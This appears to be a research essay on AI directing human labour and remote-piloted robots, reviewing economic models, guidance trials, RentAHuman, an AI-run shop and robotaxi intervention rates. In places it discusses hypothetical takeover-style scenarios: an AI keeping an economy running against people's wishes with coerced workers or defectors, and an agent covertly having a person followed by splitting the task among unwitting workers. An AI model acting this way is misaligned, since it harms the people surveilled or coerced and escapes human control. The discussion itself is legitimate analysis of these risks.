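Y = A × K^0.4 × L^0.6

Here Y is output, K is the stock of machines and buildings, L is effective labour, and A is how well the organisation uses both. The exponent of 0.6 is an assumed labour share. If the number of workers doubles and each becomes twice as productive, L quadruples. With K fixed, output rises by a factor of 4^0.6, or about 2.3. If better organisation then triples A, output rises to about 6.9 times its starting level.

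| Assumptions | Output relative to today |
|---|---|
| All three gains, with four times as many machines | 12 |
| All three gains, with the same machines | 6.9 |
| All three gains, with the same machines running twice as many hours | 9.1 |
| Same machines, but organisations improve only 2.3-fold | 5.3 |
| Same machines, no extra workers, and organisations improve only 1.7-fold | 2.6 |

Night shifts recover much of the loss, except in steelworks and chip factories that already run around the clock. The formula also overestimates what extra labour can produce, because it assumes that labour can always partly make up for missing machines, and it leaves out materials and electricity.

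In Binder's model of a robot build-out that starts from today's economy, total output takes several years to double, and machine tools are in short supply. The model keeps American production methods as they were in 2017, so it includes no gain from coaching, but coached workers would compete for the same machine tools. When Davidson and Hadshar estimate how fast automated factories could multiply, they use a two- to fourfold gain from better workers and better firms. They consider a sixfold gain too aggressive because it is hard to build factories quickly.

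A three- to sevenfold gain therefore seems more reasonable than a tenfold one for the first few years, provided AI can bring ordinary workers close to the level of the best.

### Why the gain could be larger

David Manheim, a policy researcher, objected that the estimate could be much too low because it assumes that workers' output follows a normal distribution, in which nobody is ten times as good as the average. If the distribution has a fat tail, with a few people many times better than the rest, bringing everyone up to their level would be worth far more.

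Benjamin Todd replied that studies of manual work usually find something close to a normal distribution, even when they measure output objectively. Manheim answered that these studies measure the wrong thing. The number of dishes a cook prepares is a poor guide to whether the restaurant makes money, and the differences in profit may be much larger.

An AI that watched each step of assembly and caught mistakes immediately could help a great deal with products that take many steps, because even rare mistakes add up. Suppose two people assemble a product in 100 steps at the same speed, but one makes a mistake in 1 percent of steps and the other in 0.1 percent. The careless worker finishes 37 percent of products without a fault, and the careful one finishes 90 percent, about 2.5 times as many. If the product takes 1,000 steps, the careless worker almost never makes a good one, while the careful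 worker succeeds 37 percent of the time.

But factories already inspect their work and correct faults, which greatly reduces this difference. Manheim said he had no data showing a fat tail for manual workers. Another participant in the discussion doubted that the top tenth of manual workers could still improve enormously in quality, but thought the gain could be much larger if AI redesigned the factories from scratch. Such a redesign seems the best reason to expect a gain of more than tenfold, although it would require new equipment.

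### Staffing robotics laboratories and factories

The tenfold estimate is for the whole economy. Speeding up robotics takes far fewer people, and an employer could offer them high pay, so finding enough workers is much less of a problem.

In a laboratory, workers directed by AI would save little time on any single revision. In the earlier example, assembling and debugging the elbow joint instantly would shorten the revision by less than 4 percent. The laboratory could gain more by running many projects at once. If an AI can turn any careful person into a competent technician, a shortage of experienced technicians no longer limits how many robots the laboratory can build, reset and repair.

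Factories could gain more from coaching. Harmonic Drive, for example, could find production workers near its plants more easily, because it could hire people without experience. But coaching would not supply the machines that cut the gears.

Shulman told Patel that people under AI direction could convert the car industry to making robots, as American industry converted to military production in the Second World War. Car makers produce over 60 million vehicles a year, and he estimates that the same mass of machinery would be enough for a billion human-sized robots. Sixty million cars of 1.5 tonnes each weigh as much as a billion robots of 90 kilograms each.

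Mass is a misleading measure, however. A billion robots with 30 motors each would need 30 billion motors, most of them with a precision gearbox or screw. Harmonic Drive's Ariake plant can make about 2.6 million gearboxes a year, so supplying one for each motor in one year would take over 11,000 such plants. Simpler robots and cheaper gears would reduce that number, but car factories have little of the equipment needed to make precision gearboxes or screws. Directed workers could help build and run the new plants, but they would still have to wait for the machine tools.

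### How many people an AI-run economy would need

In their conversation on self-sufficient AI, Cotra and Lee disagree about how few people could keep an AI-run economy going. Cotra defines self-sufficient AI as AI that could maintain and expand its own chips, power stations, mines and factories if every human died. She asks whether a weaker milestone might arrive much earlier, in which an AI population depends on a thousand people doing unskilled work while wearing earpieces and head-mounted cameras.

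Lee agrees that AI could run a society of directed workers a decade or more before robots could economically replace them, but he thinks this would take tens of millions of people. If a thousand people were enough, he says, the AI could instead use humanoid robots that broke down every week and keep replacing them.

Part of the disagreement is about what the number includes. Cotra explains that the thousands of people she describes would work alongside millions of robots and do only the leftover tasks. Suppose the economy needed ten million workers, counting both people and robots. If robots did 99 percent of the work, the rest would take 100,000 people. For 10,000 people to be enough, robots would have to do 99.9 percent.

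Lee rejects even this version because the leftover tasks are scattered around the world. If the economy needs something from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be at that mine to do the one job the robots can't. His examples include logging, climbing telephone poles and crawling under buildings to connect cables. A post that somebody must cover day and night takes just over four people working 40 hours a week. An economy with 100,000 such posts would need about 420,000 people, even if each had only a few minutes of work a day.

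Reaching tens of millions this way would require several million permanent posts. That seems too many if repair crews could travel and the AI left some faults unrepaired for a few days. An economy that made only chips, power and robots would also have fewer sites than today's, although Clara Collier, the moderator, doubts that anyone could separate those industries from everything that supplies them. Lee himself isn't sure whether the answer is millions, tens of millions or hundreds of millions. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people, and wants researchers to measure the number and track how it falls.

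How much the AI knows also affects whether untrained people would be enough. Lee imagines everyone in the semiconductor industry disappearing but leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks restarting the factories might take decades, because thousands of specialists know details such as which settings prevent a fault in a particular machine. Cotra replies that companies have good reason to train AI on this knowledge, and that a very capable AI could work out the rest by experiment. If Lee is right, the AI would need the specialists' knowledge as well as their physical labor.

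Binder calculates that if people must still do one task in 20, production can grow 20-fold before it needs more workers, because those freed from the other 19 can do the remaining one. This assumes that anyone can do any job. Direction by AI would make that assumption more realistic, but the freed workers would also have to be willing to move to where the work is.

### Consent, bargaining power and law

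All these estimates assume that people are available to do the work. Office workers would have to accept physical jobs in which an AI watches everything they do and tells them what to do next. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that producing the extra output might reduce people's freedom, and say they are describing what would be possible, without claiming it would be good. Lee hopes that people would refuse to live in a society run this way.

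High wages would persuade some of them. Binder expects factory work to pay better during a robot boom and thinks more people might take factory jobs while it lasted. But the AI that directs workers could also weaken each worker's position. Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Job Displacement*, argue that whether automation replaces the expert or the inexpert parts of an occupation helps to explain why wages and employment can move in opposite directions. If an AI supplies the expertise, a cleaner can repair a pump. There may then be more repair jobs, but experienced mechanics lose the scarcity that kept their pay high. An employer can also replace a directed worker more easily, since the next one needs no training.

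Workers as a group might have more power than any one of them. If the economy is short of physical labor, a strike would be very costly. Workers would also have a strong reason to use that power early, because in Shulman's account the robots they build overtake human hands and feet in less than a year. People who know their jobs will last a year may demand a share of the profits or long-term guarantees.

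Existing law would slow the change too. Many countries allow only licensed people to do electrical work, fit gas pipes or nurse patients, and getting instructions from an AI through an earpiece doesn't exempt a worker from those rules. Continuous recording raises privacy questions for customers and colleagues as well as for the worker. Courts would also have to decide who is responsible when someone follows an AI's instruction and gets hurt. Governments can change these rules, and Binder argues that places that restrict automation will lose investment to places that allow it. In an emergency, governments can also compel people to work. Britain ran short of coal miners during the Second World War and sent about one in ten of its young male conscripts to the mines, chosen by ballot.

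These limits matter most for the tenfold estimate, which depends on hundreds of millions of workers, and least for a robotics laboratory, which needs perhaps a few hundred willing people. If AI ran an economy against people's wishes, whether people could stop it by refusing to work would depend on how many workers it needed. Tens of millions of people would be hard to coerce without widespread resistance. If a few thousand were enough, as Cotra warns, coerced people or willing defectors could keep the machines running even if everyone else refused.

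## Evidence from people who work under AI instructions

Warehouse workers have taken instructions from computers since the 1990s. In voice picking, a computer reads out a shelf location through a headset. The worker walks there and reads aloud a short code posted on the shelf. If the code is right, the computer reads out how many boxes to take, and she confirms the number before it gives the next location. The system doesn't need cameras, because the stock records list where everything is and the code confirms that she is at the right shelf before she picks up a box.

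Such checks seem to work. Berger and Ludwig reported in 2007 that errors at an American food distributor fell from about 2.4 to 0.9 per 1,000 cases after it introduced voice picking. But speech may not be the best way to give these instructions. In a 2010 experiment by Kimberly Weaver and colleagues, 12 people filled orders using voice picking, two kinds of paper list, and a chart on a head-mounted display. They did best with the head-mounted display.

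Augmented-reality guides show the next step on the object itself. In 2003, Arthur Tang and colleagues had 75 people assemble toy blocks, some using a manual or a screen and others using 3D instructions overlaid on the blocks. The overlay reduced errors by 82 percent, largely because fewer early mistakes led to later ones.

Skilled workers gain less from instructions. Steven Henderson and Steven Feiner tested an augmented-reality headset on six Marine Corps mechanics working inside an armoured vehicle. The mechanics found the next part faster than they did with an ordinary monitor, but they didn't finish faster overall. Markus Funk and colleagues had factory workers follow projected instructions for at least three full days each. The instructions helped untrained workers learn the job but slowed experienced ones. Experts already know which part comes next, so the instructions only delay them.

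### Trials with language models

Voice picking and projected instructions work only for jobs that somebody has programmed in advance, but a language model could in principle direct a job without that preparation, such as the cleaner's pump repair.

The largest test so far took place in a biology laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025. Participants had eight weeks of four-hour sessions to complete a series of laboratory tasks without a human teacher. Of those with AI, 5.2 percent completed the three core tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of those without. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 27 percent with AI and 12 percent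 without.

So few people finished that even if AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting it. The people with AI got further through most of the procedures. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, their best estimate was that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. AI might therefore have made no difference or even made success slightly less likely, but a tenfold gain is very unlikely.

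This trial tested a much weaker arrangement than the one Shulman described. Participants asked questions when they chose to, and 40 percent of those with AI never sent it a picture. No system monitored their work or interrupted them when they made mistakes. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because a video shows how a movement looks. The models tested are also old by now. No comparable trial of late-2026 models seems to have appeared, so nobody knows how much better they would do.

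The gain from AI help is much clearer when the whole task is on a screen. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to AI raised novices' accuracy on biology questions and coding problems from about 5 percent to over 17 percent. A novice can copy a correct answer onto a written test but still has to carry it out in a laboratory.

An experiment at the University of Michigan came closer to continuous direction. In *Towards Effective Human-in-the-Loop Assistive AI Agents*, Bellos, Li and colleagues (2025) had 12 students make tea, a sandwich and a quesadilla, and apply a tourniquet. Each student did every task once with no help, once with paper instructions and once with an AI agent in an augmented-reality headset, for a total of 144 sessions. The agent followed the camera image, answered questions and started a conversation if the student did a step out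 of order or took too long. Bellos and colleagues report that the agent improved task completion. But each student did every task three times, so the effect of practice is hard to separate from the effect of guidance. The agent also took its steps from a library that people had prepared.

People tend to like such systems. In a user study of *Pro²Assist* (2026), which gives step-by-step help through smart glasses, people found it useful and were willing to adopt it for everyday tasks. But liking a system is weak evidence that it improves performance, and the liking may not last. In the laboratory trial, participants' belief that AI was helping them declined between weeks two and eight.

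The clearest success comes from a phone app that guides people through CPR as they perform it, without using a language model. *Real-Time Smartphone Guidance Improves Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation (CPR) Performance* (Vallianatou, Kapadohos and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial of 204 Greek adults in a simulated emergency, in which the app improved the performance of both trained and untrained people. Chest compressions suit a machine instructor because they repeat one simple movement at a steady rate, and the correct rate and depth are known.

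### Where an instruction goes wrong

Suppose an AI tells a beginner to tighten an 8-millimetre steel bolt. An experienced mechanic does this by feel. For the beginner to do it well, the AI has to see the situation correctly and put the action into words, and the beginner has to understand and follow the instructions. If something goes wrong, the AI also has to notice in time.

The first difficulty is friction. The force with which a bolt clamps two parts together is roughly

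F = T / (K d)

where T is the torque on the wrench, d is the bolt's diameter and K is a number that depends mostly on friction. With a dry thread and K at 0.2, a torque of 25 newton-metres gives a clamping force of about 15,600 newtons. If the thread is oily and K is 0.12, the same torque gives 26,000 newtons. A common grade of bolt this size starts to stretch permanently at a little over 21,000. So even a torque wrench, which clicks at the right torque, can ruin the bolt if the AI hasn't noticed a film of oil.

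Cameras often miss such details, and the person holding the camera may not know how to capture them. *Lost in Instructions* (2026) studied blind people who assembled and repaired products with AI-rewritten manuals and AI apps that describe images. The apps sometimes warned that a picture was cut off but didn't explain how to move the camera.

If the beginner has only an ordinary wrench, the AI has to describe how hard to pull. "Snug" means little to someone who has never tightened a bolt, and she can't tell from "firmly" whether to use her wrist or her whole weight. The AI could say "an eighth of a turn after it stops spinning freely", which replaces the force with an angle she can see. But that works only if the parts are already pressed flat together and she can recognise when the bolt stops spinning freely.

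On emergency calls too, simpler wording helped people decide what to do more than it helped them do it well. *Reducing cognitive load in dispatcher-assisted CPR* tested a simpler script for the dispatchers who talk untrained callers through resuscitation. With this script, callers recognised the cardiac arrest and started compressions faster, but the overall quality of their resuscitation stayed the same.

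Corrections often come too late. The bolt may go from properly tight to overstretched in a fraction of a turn, which takes less than a second, and its head looks the same in both states. An AI that needs two seconds to look, decide and speak will speak only after the damage is done. It may not speak at all. In an example from *GuideMe* (2026), a person making a pizza in a mug asks for warnings about mistakes. The assistant should stop them just before they add the salt and ask for a clean, dry measuring spoon. GPT-5.2 stayed silent, and Gemini 3.1 Pro said "Perfect" and moved on to the baking soda. This is one example, and both models now have better successors, but timing an interruption is a separate skill from giving the recipe's steps.

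An assistant can also interrupt too often. Scientists interviewed for *Beyond the Desk* (2026) generally wanted an assistant that stayed in the background unless they asked for help or it needed to flag a critical error.

Small weaknesses add up over a long job, just as they do for robots. In *Lost in Instructions*, participants got less than half of the steps right without human help. The scoring counted every step after the first error as wrong, so someone who gets each step right 90 percent of the time would average about 48 percent on a 15-step task.

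Tools can remove many of these failures. For example, some washers squeeze out coloured silicone that a camera can see once the bolt is tight enough. In *Toward Self-Repairing Ubiquitous Robots Using Goal-Oriented Agentic AI in Human-Robot Interactions* (2026), people repaired a robot's wiring under AI guidance, a task chosen to include an observable signal that the repair had worked. An AI that redesigned workplaces could add such signals widely. Where no tool exists, the beginner has to practise. She could learn the feel of an 8-millimetre bolt by tightening a dozen spare ones until they break, but learning to weld a pipe takes months.

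### RentAHuman

AI agents can find and hire workers on RentAHuman, a marketplace that opened on 1 February 2026. *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* (Becher, 2026) reports that an agent can message a person directly or advertise a task, which the site calls a bounty. The site releases the payment after the worker uploads proof, usually a photo. Semafor describes an agent that was helping to run a convention and paid someone to deliver more beer when it noticed the supply was running low.

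Such cases seem to be rare. By 11 March, over 590,000 people had signed up, but a co-founder put the number of completed jobs at about 5,500, fewer than one per 100 sign-ups. Becher counted 11,300 active bounties, but that figure is probably far too high. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) found only 303 live listings on 20 February, when the homepage reported 12,049, and concluded that the homepage figure counted every position ever offered. The site had 539,000 registered workers at the time, almost 1,800 per live listing, although some listings had several positions.

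Even the 5,500 jobs are in doubt. Artificial Studio's *The AI story that was too good to be true* (2026), a blog post by a software vendor, describes an investigation by the German newspaper Die Zeit. A researcher downloaded the site's unprotected data in February and found no bookings on any profile. Over 400,000 of the 500,000 profiles were duplicates. This doesn't necessarily contradict the founder's count, which is later and may include bounties that might not appear as bookings, but no outsider has confirmed that count.

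In Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026), WIRED reporter Reece Rogers recounts offering himself for as little as $5 an hour and earning nothing in two days. No agent contacted him, so he applied for jobs himself. The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing* describes the jobs. One agent offered him $110 to deliver flowers and marketing material, and sent him ten messages in 24 hours when he hesitated. Another job offered 50 cents for each flyer he put up. He took a taxi to collect the flyers, but the contact changed the meeting point while he was on his way, and the flyers weren't ready when he arrived. All the jobs turned out to be advertising for AI startups.

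Most of RentAHuman's customers appear to be human. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) examined 981 listings from the end of May, all but one of them from RentAHuman. More than half had already been cancelled. Of the 779 that advertised a real task, 676 were labelled as posted by a person and only 72 were linked to an agent or bot. Fewer than half involved physical work. Physical work was more common in the listings linked to agents (75 percent, compared with 45 percent), but those listings came from just 20 account names.

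The site's growth in sign-ups has slowed sharply. RentAHuman's homepage, *Hire humans for any task*, now advertises over 787,000 profiles, only slightly more than the 776,000 it reported in July. According to Y Combinator's *RentAHuman*, the company has a team of three and has moved partly into collecting data for AI and robotics companies, including recordings of household chores. It is also experimenting with a laundromat managed by AI. Its data collection helps to train robots, but in the same way as the companies that already pay people to wear cameras.

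RentAHuman shows that an AI can find willing people very cheaply. It provides little evidence about how well an AI could direct them, because most of its tasks need no expertise and few of its customers are AIs.

### Shops run by AI

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by letting them run businesses, signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco, gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and told it to make a profit. Andon Market opened on 1 April 2026, according to Pirate Wires. Luna, which runs on the model Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose the stock, set the prices and hired three people. It manages them by phone and email and watches the shop through security cameras.

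The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* (2026) describes many mistakes by Luna, the AI manager. Luna ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and put the other 999 on sale. It lost the staff rota the day after opening and had to email everyone to ask who could come in. When two visitors tried to buy mugs in June, Luna was offline and the employee on duty had no authority to take payment. The purchase took about two weeks of emails, and the mugs arrived broken.

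The dismissed employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it, and recommended letting him go only after Andon Labs told it to look up its own rules. People at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. One of the founders thought a human boss would have acted much sooner.

Andon Labs' AI-run shop in San Francisco had still not made a profit in August. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) relays a September report that the shop had no customers and was losing money quickly. Andon Labs also has an AI-run café in Stockholm. Fortune (2026) reports that a café's lead agent advertised for a barista, interviewed candidates by phone and made the offers itself.

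These failures come from poor memory, poor scheduling and an AI manager that can disappear without leaving anyone in charge. They have little to do with explaining physical work, since shop assistants already know how to stack a shelf. A robotics laboratory run this way would leave technicians idle partway through building a robot hand. Newer models should be better at all of this, and Andon Labs could have let the staff take payments. But an AI that directs thousands of people must also handle routine management reliably, and the evidence that it can is still poor.

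### How workers respond

Some people dislike the arrangement itself. The Israeli news site ynet reported that other workers called working under Luna nauseating and disgusting.

Experiments suggest that the purpose of the monitoring matters. Rachel Schlund and Emily Zitek (2024) ran four experiments with about 1,200 people, who recalled, experienced or imagined surveillance by a person or an algorithm. People under algorithmic surveillance generally felt less autonomous, did worse at generating ideas and were more inclined to resist than people watched by a person. Much of the resentment went away when the researchers presented the monitoring as a way to help people improve rather than to judge them. An AI that only coaches might therefore get more cooperation than one that also reports mistakes to the boss. But employers will be tempted to combine the two, since the same recordings can be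 used for coaching and for reporting mistakes.

The best-known injury figures come from Amazon's warehouses, where software assigns tasks and tracks each worker's pace. The Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of American unions, calculated from official records that these warehouses had 6.8 serious injuries per 100 full-time workers in 2021, compared with 3.3 in other warehouses. Amazon disputes that its pace of work is to blame, and the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference is due to the software rather than the robots or the kind of goods. The New York Times reported in 2021 that Amazon's turnover among hourly workers was about 150 percent a year.

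Legislators have begun to respond. Since 2022, California has required large warehouse employers to tell workers their quotas, and has banned quotas that prevent workers from taking breaks. European Union member states had until 2 December 2026 to write a directive on platform work into national law. It requires a person, not an algorithm, to make any decision to suspend or dismiss a platform worker. Neither rule limits how closely an AI may direct a worker's hand movements.

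Directing workers closely could change their legal status, however. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026), a commentary by an Iranian lawyer, points out that the UK Supreme Court gave Uber drivers the rights of workers largely because the company controlled them so tightly. An AI that specifies every movement controls people even more tightly. But an AI can't be sued, so a court would have to decide whether the employer is the AI's developer, the company that uses it or the marketplace.

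The commentary also describes how an agent could have someone followed without any worker knowing. One person notes when a man leaves a building, another photographs an address and a third writes down a number plate. This weakens the hope that people could stop a dangerous AI by refusing to work for it, because they can refuse only if they understand what the work is for.

### Which tasks suit AI instruction

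| What makes the task hard | How well instruction works | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the right part or place, in the right order | Well, mostly for beginners | Voice picking and augmented reality |
| Keeping to a rate or amount that an instrument can measure | Well | Resuscitation app |
| Following an unfamiliar recipe with familiar movements | Probably well, if the AI sees mistakes in time | Small cooking trial |
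| Judging by eye or touch, or moving with practised skill | Modestly at best so far | Laboratory trial with 2025 models |
| Working fast at a job one already knows | Badly, and it can slow people down | Factory study with projected instructions |

Much of the work in a robotics laboratory belongs in the upper rows. Putting objects back after a trial, swapping a motor or assembling a hand from standard modules mostly means choosing the right parts and fitting them in the right order. Other work, such as bonding a strain gauge to a force sensor or finding the source of a faint grinding noise, takes trained manual skill or a trained ear.

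There is less evidence for the economy as a whole. No trial has yet shown that AI direction can double an ordinary manual worker's output, as the tenfold estimate assumes. The gain should be smallest among people who already know their jobs and largest among people who change jobs, such as office workers sent to a factory. They would also need practice, but for many skills the delay would be short, since two weeks of full-time practice is about 4 percent of a working year. If a trade takes three years to learn, human hands may no longer be needed by the time workers have learned it.

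## Robots piloted by remote workers

In remote piloting, the robot does the physical work and a person somewhere else supplies whatever its software lacks, the reverse of a worker carrying out an AI's instructions. The person's role can range from controlling every movement to giving occasional advice.

| Arrangement | What the person does | Who reacts to a sudden obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous teleoperation | Controls every movement | The person |
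| Takeover on request | Gets a stuck robot out of trouble, then hands control back | The person during the takeover, otherwise the robot |
| Advice on request (remote assistance) | Answers a question or approves a plan | The robot |
| Supervision of a fleet | Monitors many robots and helps the few that need it | The robot, until the person steps in |

Companies that run driverless vehicles stress the difference between advising a vehicle and taking control of it. Aurora (2026), which operates driverless trucks, told US Senator Edward Markey that its staff cannot steer, brake or accelerate a truck. May Mobility told him that its staff suggest driving choices or approve ones the vehicle proposes. Tesla told him that its operators can, as a last resort, take direct control of a robotaxi and drive it at up to 10 miles an hour.

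### Delay and missing touch

Direct control depends on a loop that has to close many times during a task. With illustrative timings, it looks like this:

1. The robot's camera takes a picture and a computer compresses it (50 milliseconds).
2. The network carries it to the operator (50).
3. The operator's headset displays it (30).
4. The operator sees that the gripper is off course and moves a joystick (250).
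5. The network carries the command back (50).
6. The motors start to move (20).

The control loop takes 450 milliseconds, 200 of which come from the equipment, so a gripper moving at 20 centimetres a second travels 9 centimetres before the operator's correction starts.

Even modest delays hurt performance. In 1993, Scott MacKenzie and Colin Ware had people move a cursor to targets on a screen. A delay of 225 milliseconds made them 64 percent slower and more than tripled their error rate, and the slowdown was worst for difficult targets. With longer delays, people change their strategy. William Ferrell's experiments with remote manipulators in the 1960s found that operators make a small move, wait to see the result and then make the next one. A task then takes roughly

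T = T₀ + nd

where T₀ is the time without delay, n the number of separate moves and d the delay after each. A 20-second task with 15 moves takes 27.5 seconds if the delay is half a second and 65 seconds if it is three.

Operators are mainly clumsier when they can't feel what the robot touches. Christopher Wagner and colleagues had people use a remote surgical robot to expose an artificial artery in a model. Without force feedback, they pressed at least 50 percent harder on average and made over three times as many errors that would have damaged tissue, but they weren't significantly slower.

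Tests with cursors and model arteries are only a rough guide to housework. In October 2025, Joanna Stern of the Wall Street Journal watched a person pilot NEO, a home humanoid made by 1X, and it took five minutes to put three items in a dishwasher. That time reflects the robot and the interface as well as the delay, but it is much longer than a worker would need in person.

Limiting a vehicle's speed can make the delay in remote driving tolerable. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers over 4 metres in that time, but at Tesla's limit of 10 miles (16 kilometres) an hour it covers about 1.3 metres.

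Delay matters much less when remote workers only give advice, because the vehicle keeps driving itself while it waits. A signal typically takes 150 milliseconds to travel one way between a Waymo car and the company's American staff, and 250 milliseconds between a car and staff abroad. A question and its answer therefore spend 300 to 500 milliseconds in transit, which would be risky for steering but hardly matters when the question is whether a road is closed. Wrong answers are more dangerous than late ones, and Markey's office describes a federal investigation which found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after a remote worker gave the car incorrect information.

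### How many robots one person can look after

The staff a fleet needs depends on how often its robots ask for help and how long each request takes:

operators per robot ≈ (interventions per hour × minutes per intervention) / 60

A robot that needs six three-minute interventions an hour takes up 18 minutes of an operator's time, or 0.3 of an operator. A robot that needs one every ten hours takes up 0.005 of an operator. In theory, one person could look after three robots of the first kind or 200 of the second.

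Several robots sometimes need help at the same moment, so a company needs spare staff. The table assumes that each robot requests help at random times, once every ten hours on average, and that the company wants to answer 98 to 99 percent of requests immediately.

| Robots | Average number of busy operators | Operators needed on duty | Robots per operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 | 3 | 33 |
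| 10,000 | 50 | 67 | 149 |

Large fleets need proportionally fewer spare operators because random peaks in requests for help even out. This no longer holds when one event affects many robots at once. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo's cars could treat a dark junction as a four-way stop, but some first sent staff a request to confirm this. The surge of requests created a backlog, and stopped cars added to the congestion.

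### Shelf-stocking robots run from Manila

The Tokyo startup Telexistence has robots in the back rooms of over 300 of the city's convenience stores. About 60 people in Manila monitor them, according to a report by the news site Rest of World quoted in Human Progress' *Japanese convenience stores are hiring robots run by workers in the Philippines*. When a robot drops a can, a worker puts on a virtual-reality headset and uses joysticks to make the robot pick it up. The workers have to step in about 4 percent of the time, according to Outsource Accelerator's *Filipinos steer Japan's robots as AI jobs move offshore*.

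Even occasional help can add up to a lot compared with the small job the robot does. *One Cool Robot*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes an arm on a rail that moves up to 1,000 drinks containers a day. If a remote worker has to help with 4 percent of those, for three minutes each time, a robot moving 1,000 containers needs two hours of help a day. Oitzman, of The Robot Report, writes that each robot replaces one to three hours of human work a day.

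The number of staff is further evidence that the arrangement probably saves less labour than the 4 percent figure suggests. If the 60 people are the entire workforce and work 40 hours a week, they provide a little over an hour a day for each of 300 robots. Not all of that time goes into rescues, however, and Holistic News reports that one operator can supervise up to 50 robots. Part of the arrangement's advantage is that labour costs less in Manila, where Holistic News puts the operators' pay at no more than about $300 a month, roughly a quarter of what a full-time job at Japan's minimum wage pays.

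Telexistence hires pilots in low-wage countries to help its robots. This only partly answers sceptics who ask why employers don't hire such pilots, because each robot does one simple job mostly by itself and the pilots step in when it fails.

### A home robot with a human fallback

1X wants people to control a much more general machine, its NEO robot. Mielnik (2026), in *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*, reports that NEO costs $20,000, or $499 a month, and should reach American homes by the end of 2026. Operators will control it at first because it can't yet work fully on its own.

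Whether the subscription makes money could depend on where those operators live. If a customer wants an hour of piloted housework a day, an operator paid an American wage of $20 an hour costs about $600 a month, more than the subscription. At the Manila operators' pay, the same hours cost about $50. At the American wage, 1X could earn money from a regular user only if NEO did most of the work itself.

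Outsiders can't easily tell how much NEO can do alone. *1X NEO机器人手部大升级* (钟, 2026) cites a Wired interview revealing that engineers had pre-programmed or remotely controlled some of the movements in a video of the robot's new hands. *Home robots can already walk* (Vargas, 2026) concludes that the hardware is impressive but still needs reliable autonomy before it can handle everyday chores.

Other companies' videos can be just as unclear. Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026) checked ten videos from robot makers for a statement that the robot was acting by itself. Three, all from Figure, had one, and a fourth was partly labelled. Five had none, and the last had no captions to check. Viewers have no way of knowing whether the robot in an unlabelled video was acting by itself.

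### Robotaxis

Robotaxis are the largest test of remote assistance. Waymo's *Advice, not control* reports that about 70 assistants were on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles in February 2026, or one for every 43 vehicles. Three years earlier, its rival Cruise had one for every 15 to 20, according to Kyle Vogt, then Cruise's chief executive.

Waymo's ratio doesn't show how often the cars need help. With 70 people on duty at all times, the staff work 11,760 hours a week, while the cars drive about 4 million miles. Waymo told Markey that a typical interaction lasts only seconds. If each took ten seconds, the staff could handle about one request per mile driven. The actual rate may be far lower, since staff are not always busy and Waymo says its cars resolve the vast majority of requests before anyone answers. All seven companies that Markey questioned refused to disclose their rates.

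Official statistics can also miss this kind of help. Senator Edward J. Markey's office cites a Reuters report about a former Waymo remote operator who recalled intervening around 30 times a day. For 2020, Waymo reported 21 "disengagements" in over 600,000 miles. The figures may differ because they count different things, but a reader who saw only the official one would have underestimated the human role.

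Companies also use the word "autonomous" loosely. In a March 2026 letter, Tesla told Markey that it had run a fully autonomous service in Austin since June 2025. Five months after the letter, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) reported that the fleet appeared to have only just begun operating without supervision.

Remote assistants are also only some of the workers that robotaxis still need. *Driverless taxis still need workers, and that may shape robotaxi economics* (Salvador, 2026) summarises a model in which robotaxis need 57 to 76 percent fewer frontline workers than ordinary taxis. People still have to clean and repair the cars and fetch the ones that break down, and remote advice can't replace that work.

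### Whether robots need less help over time

The most detailed trend data come from Seoul, where Woowa Brothers runs delivery robots for its Baemin app. In *Baemin delivery robots complete 99.2% of journeys without human help*, Lee Kyung-min (2026) reports that remote interventions per delivery have fallen to about an eighth of their February 2025 level, halving roughly every seven months. One operator can now oversee more than 20 robots, up from two or three.

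Better robots may not explain all of this. Operators used to watch every robot continuously, and may have stepped in when the robot would have managed on its own. The company now calls them only when a robot needs something. The 99.2 percent figure is also a share of distance, not of deliveries. On a two-kilometre trip, the other 0.8 percent is 16 metres, about the width of a large road, so a robot could need help on every trip and still reach 99.2 percent.

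Rojas (2026), in *A delivery robot completes 99.2 percent of its route alone*, relays a similar claim from Serve Robotics, which has more than 2,000 delivery robots in the United States. In December 2026, Serve announced that it had cut interventions by a third by replacing its hand-written navigation rules with a single trained policy. BTW Media's *Serve Robotics has to prove the delivery not the robot* notes that Serve has not published how often its robots need help or how many each supervisor handles.

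Every figure below comes from the company concerned, and each leaves out something important.

| Company | Reported change | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Woowa Brothers | Interventions per delivery down to about one-eighth in under two years | The number of interventions at either date |
| Serve Robotics | Interventions down by a third with a new policy | The number before or after |
| Motional | Unusual stationary obstacles fell from 90 to 6 percent of remote interactions since 2022 | The total number of interactions |
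| Waymo | Requests per mile "materially reduced" | Any number |

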